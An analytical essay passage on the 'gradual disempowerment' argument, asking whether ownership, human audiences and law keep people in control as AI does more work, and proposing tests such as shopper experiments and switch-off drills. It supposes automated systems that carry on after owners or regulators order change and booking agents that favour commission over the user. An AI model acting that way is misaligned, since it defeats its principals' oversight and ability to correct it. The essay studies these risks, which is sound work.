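Ownership seems to offer people strong protection. As *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out, if AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition gives nobody a reason to let AI own property, because owners can leave every business decision to AI and still keep the profits. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems did earn. On this account, the likely result is that a few people become extremely rich while humanity as a whole stays in charge.

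Duvenaud doubts that ownership is so secure. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. This can happen without anyone taking their property. If an owner's wealth grows by 5% a year while all wealth grows by 20%, after 20 years the owner is about 2.7 times richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen to about 7% of what it was.

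But the aristocrats lost ground to other people. For people as a group to lose ground to machines, either the law would have to let AI systems own property, or owners would have to lose control of what they own. Duvenaud's other example, of absolute monarchs who became figureheads, is closer to the second. Christiano's investors, who keep their shares but believe whatever their advisers tell them, are closer still. Most people own too little capital to live on, so human ownership would protect them only if the owners or the state chose to share.

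Human audiences are another possible constraint. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI may produce most culture, but people with money will still decide what succeeds. It also argues that people who choose content that helps them flourish will visibly do better, and others will copy them. This depends on people doing the choosing, but bots already play songs and language models already referee papers, so a high play count or review score no longer proves that a person listened or read.

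Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a holiday, and it compares hotels by reading reviews that other AI systems wrote. The hotels now have to impress the agent. If it works faithfully for her, they face closer scrutiny than before, because it can check far more than she could. If it earns commission, or has learned to favor confident prose, a hotel can win bookings without giving anyone a better holiday. She can judge the holiday she gets, but not the ones the agent rejected. Her preferences remain a real constraint only if she can find out what other agents would have chosen and switch to one of them.

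The law may be too slow to keep up with AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and may not carry over to AI. If a court takes two years to rule on a pricing system that its owner revises every week, the system will have changed about a hundred times by then. Courts could use AI to work faster, and cheap legal advice from AI would help people who can't afford a lawyer. But someone would still have to check that the AI applied the law as people intended.

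Laws also depend on what people think deserves protection. Duvenaud imagines that society might come to see supporting human beings as irresponsible if the same resources could support millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. This is speculation, but it illustrates how people could lose legal rights through a change in culture, even if no company or official had attacked those rights directly.

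### What would count for or against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several signs that people are losing influence, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, how much popular content people create, and how complicated laws become. Most of these measure delegation, which many critics also expect to increase. More delegation would show that the conditions for disempowerment were spreading, but not that people were worse off or less able to get their way.

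The most useful evidence would come from cases in which people want one thing and an automated system's incentives favour another.

| What to observe | Result that would support the argument | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that come to rely on taxes from AI companies | They cut schools and health care more than similar governments do, against voters' wishes | They keep or raise this spending |
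| Companies that insist on human approval | They lose business even when customers prefer how they work | They keep their customers, or rules hold rivals to the same standard |
| Owners and regulators who order an automated system to change | It carries on much as before, or stopping it costs too much | It changes promptly and at a tolerable cost |
| Purchases by AI agents | Buyers who see the alternatives often wish they had chosen for themselves | Buyers prefer the agents' choices to their own |
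| Leaders whose AI warns them that they are losing control | They carry on because their rivals do | They change course or reach an agreement |

Some of these tests are possible now. Researchers could randomly assign shoppers to choose for themselves or use an agent, then show each shopper the options they missed. Regulators could ask companies to practise switching off an automated system and record how long it takes to restore the service without it. Comparing governments will take longer, because a state that relies on AI companies for revenue may differ from its neighbours in many other ways.

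Good results in the next few years would not refute the argument, since its supporters expect the greatest harm when people's work is hardly needed. But they could always say it was too early to tell. To make the argument testable, they would have to say in advance, for example, how much of a government's revenue must come from AI before they expect its schools to suffer.
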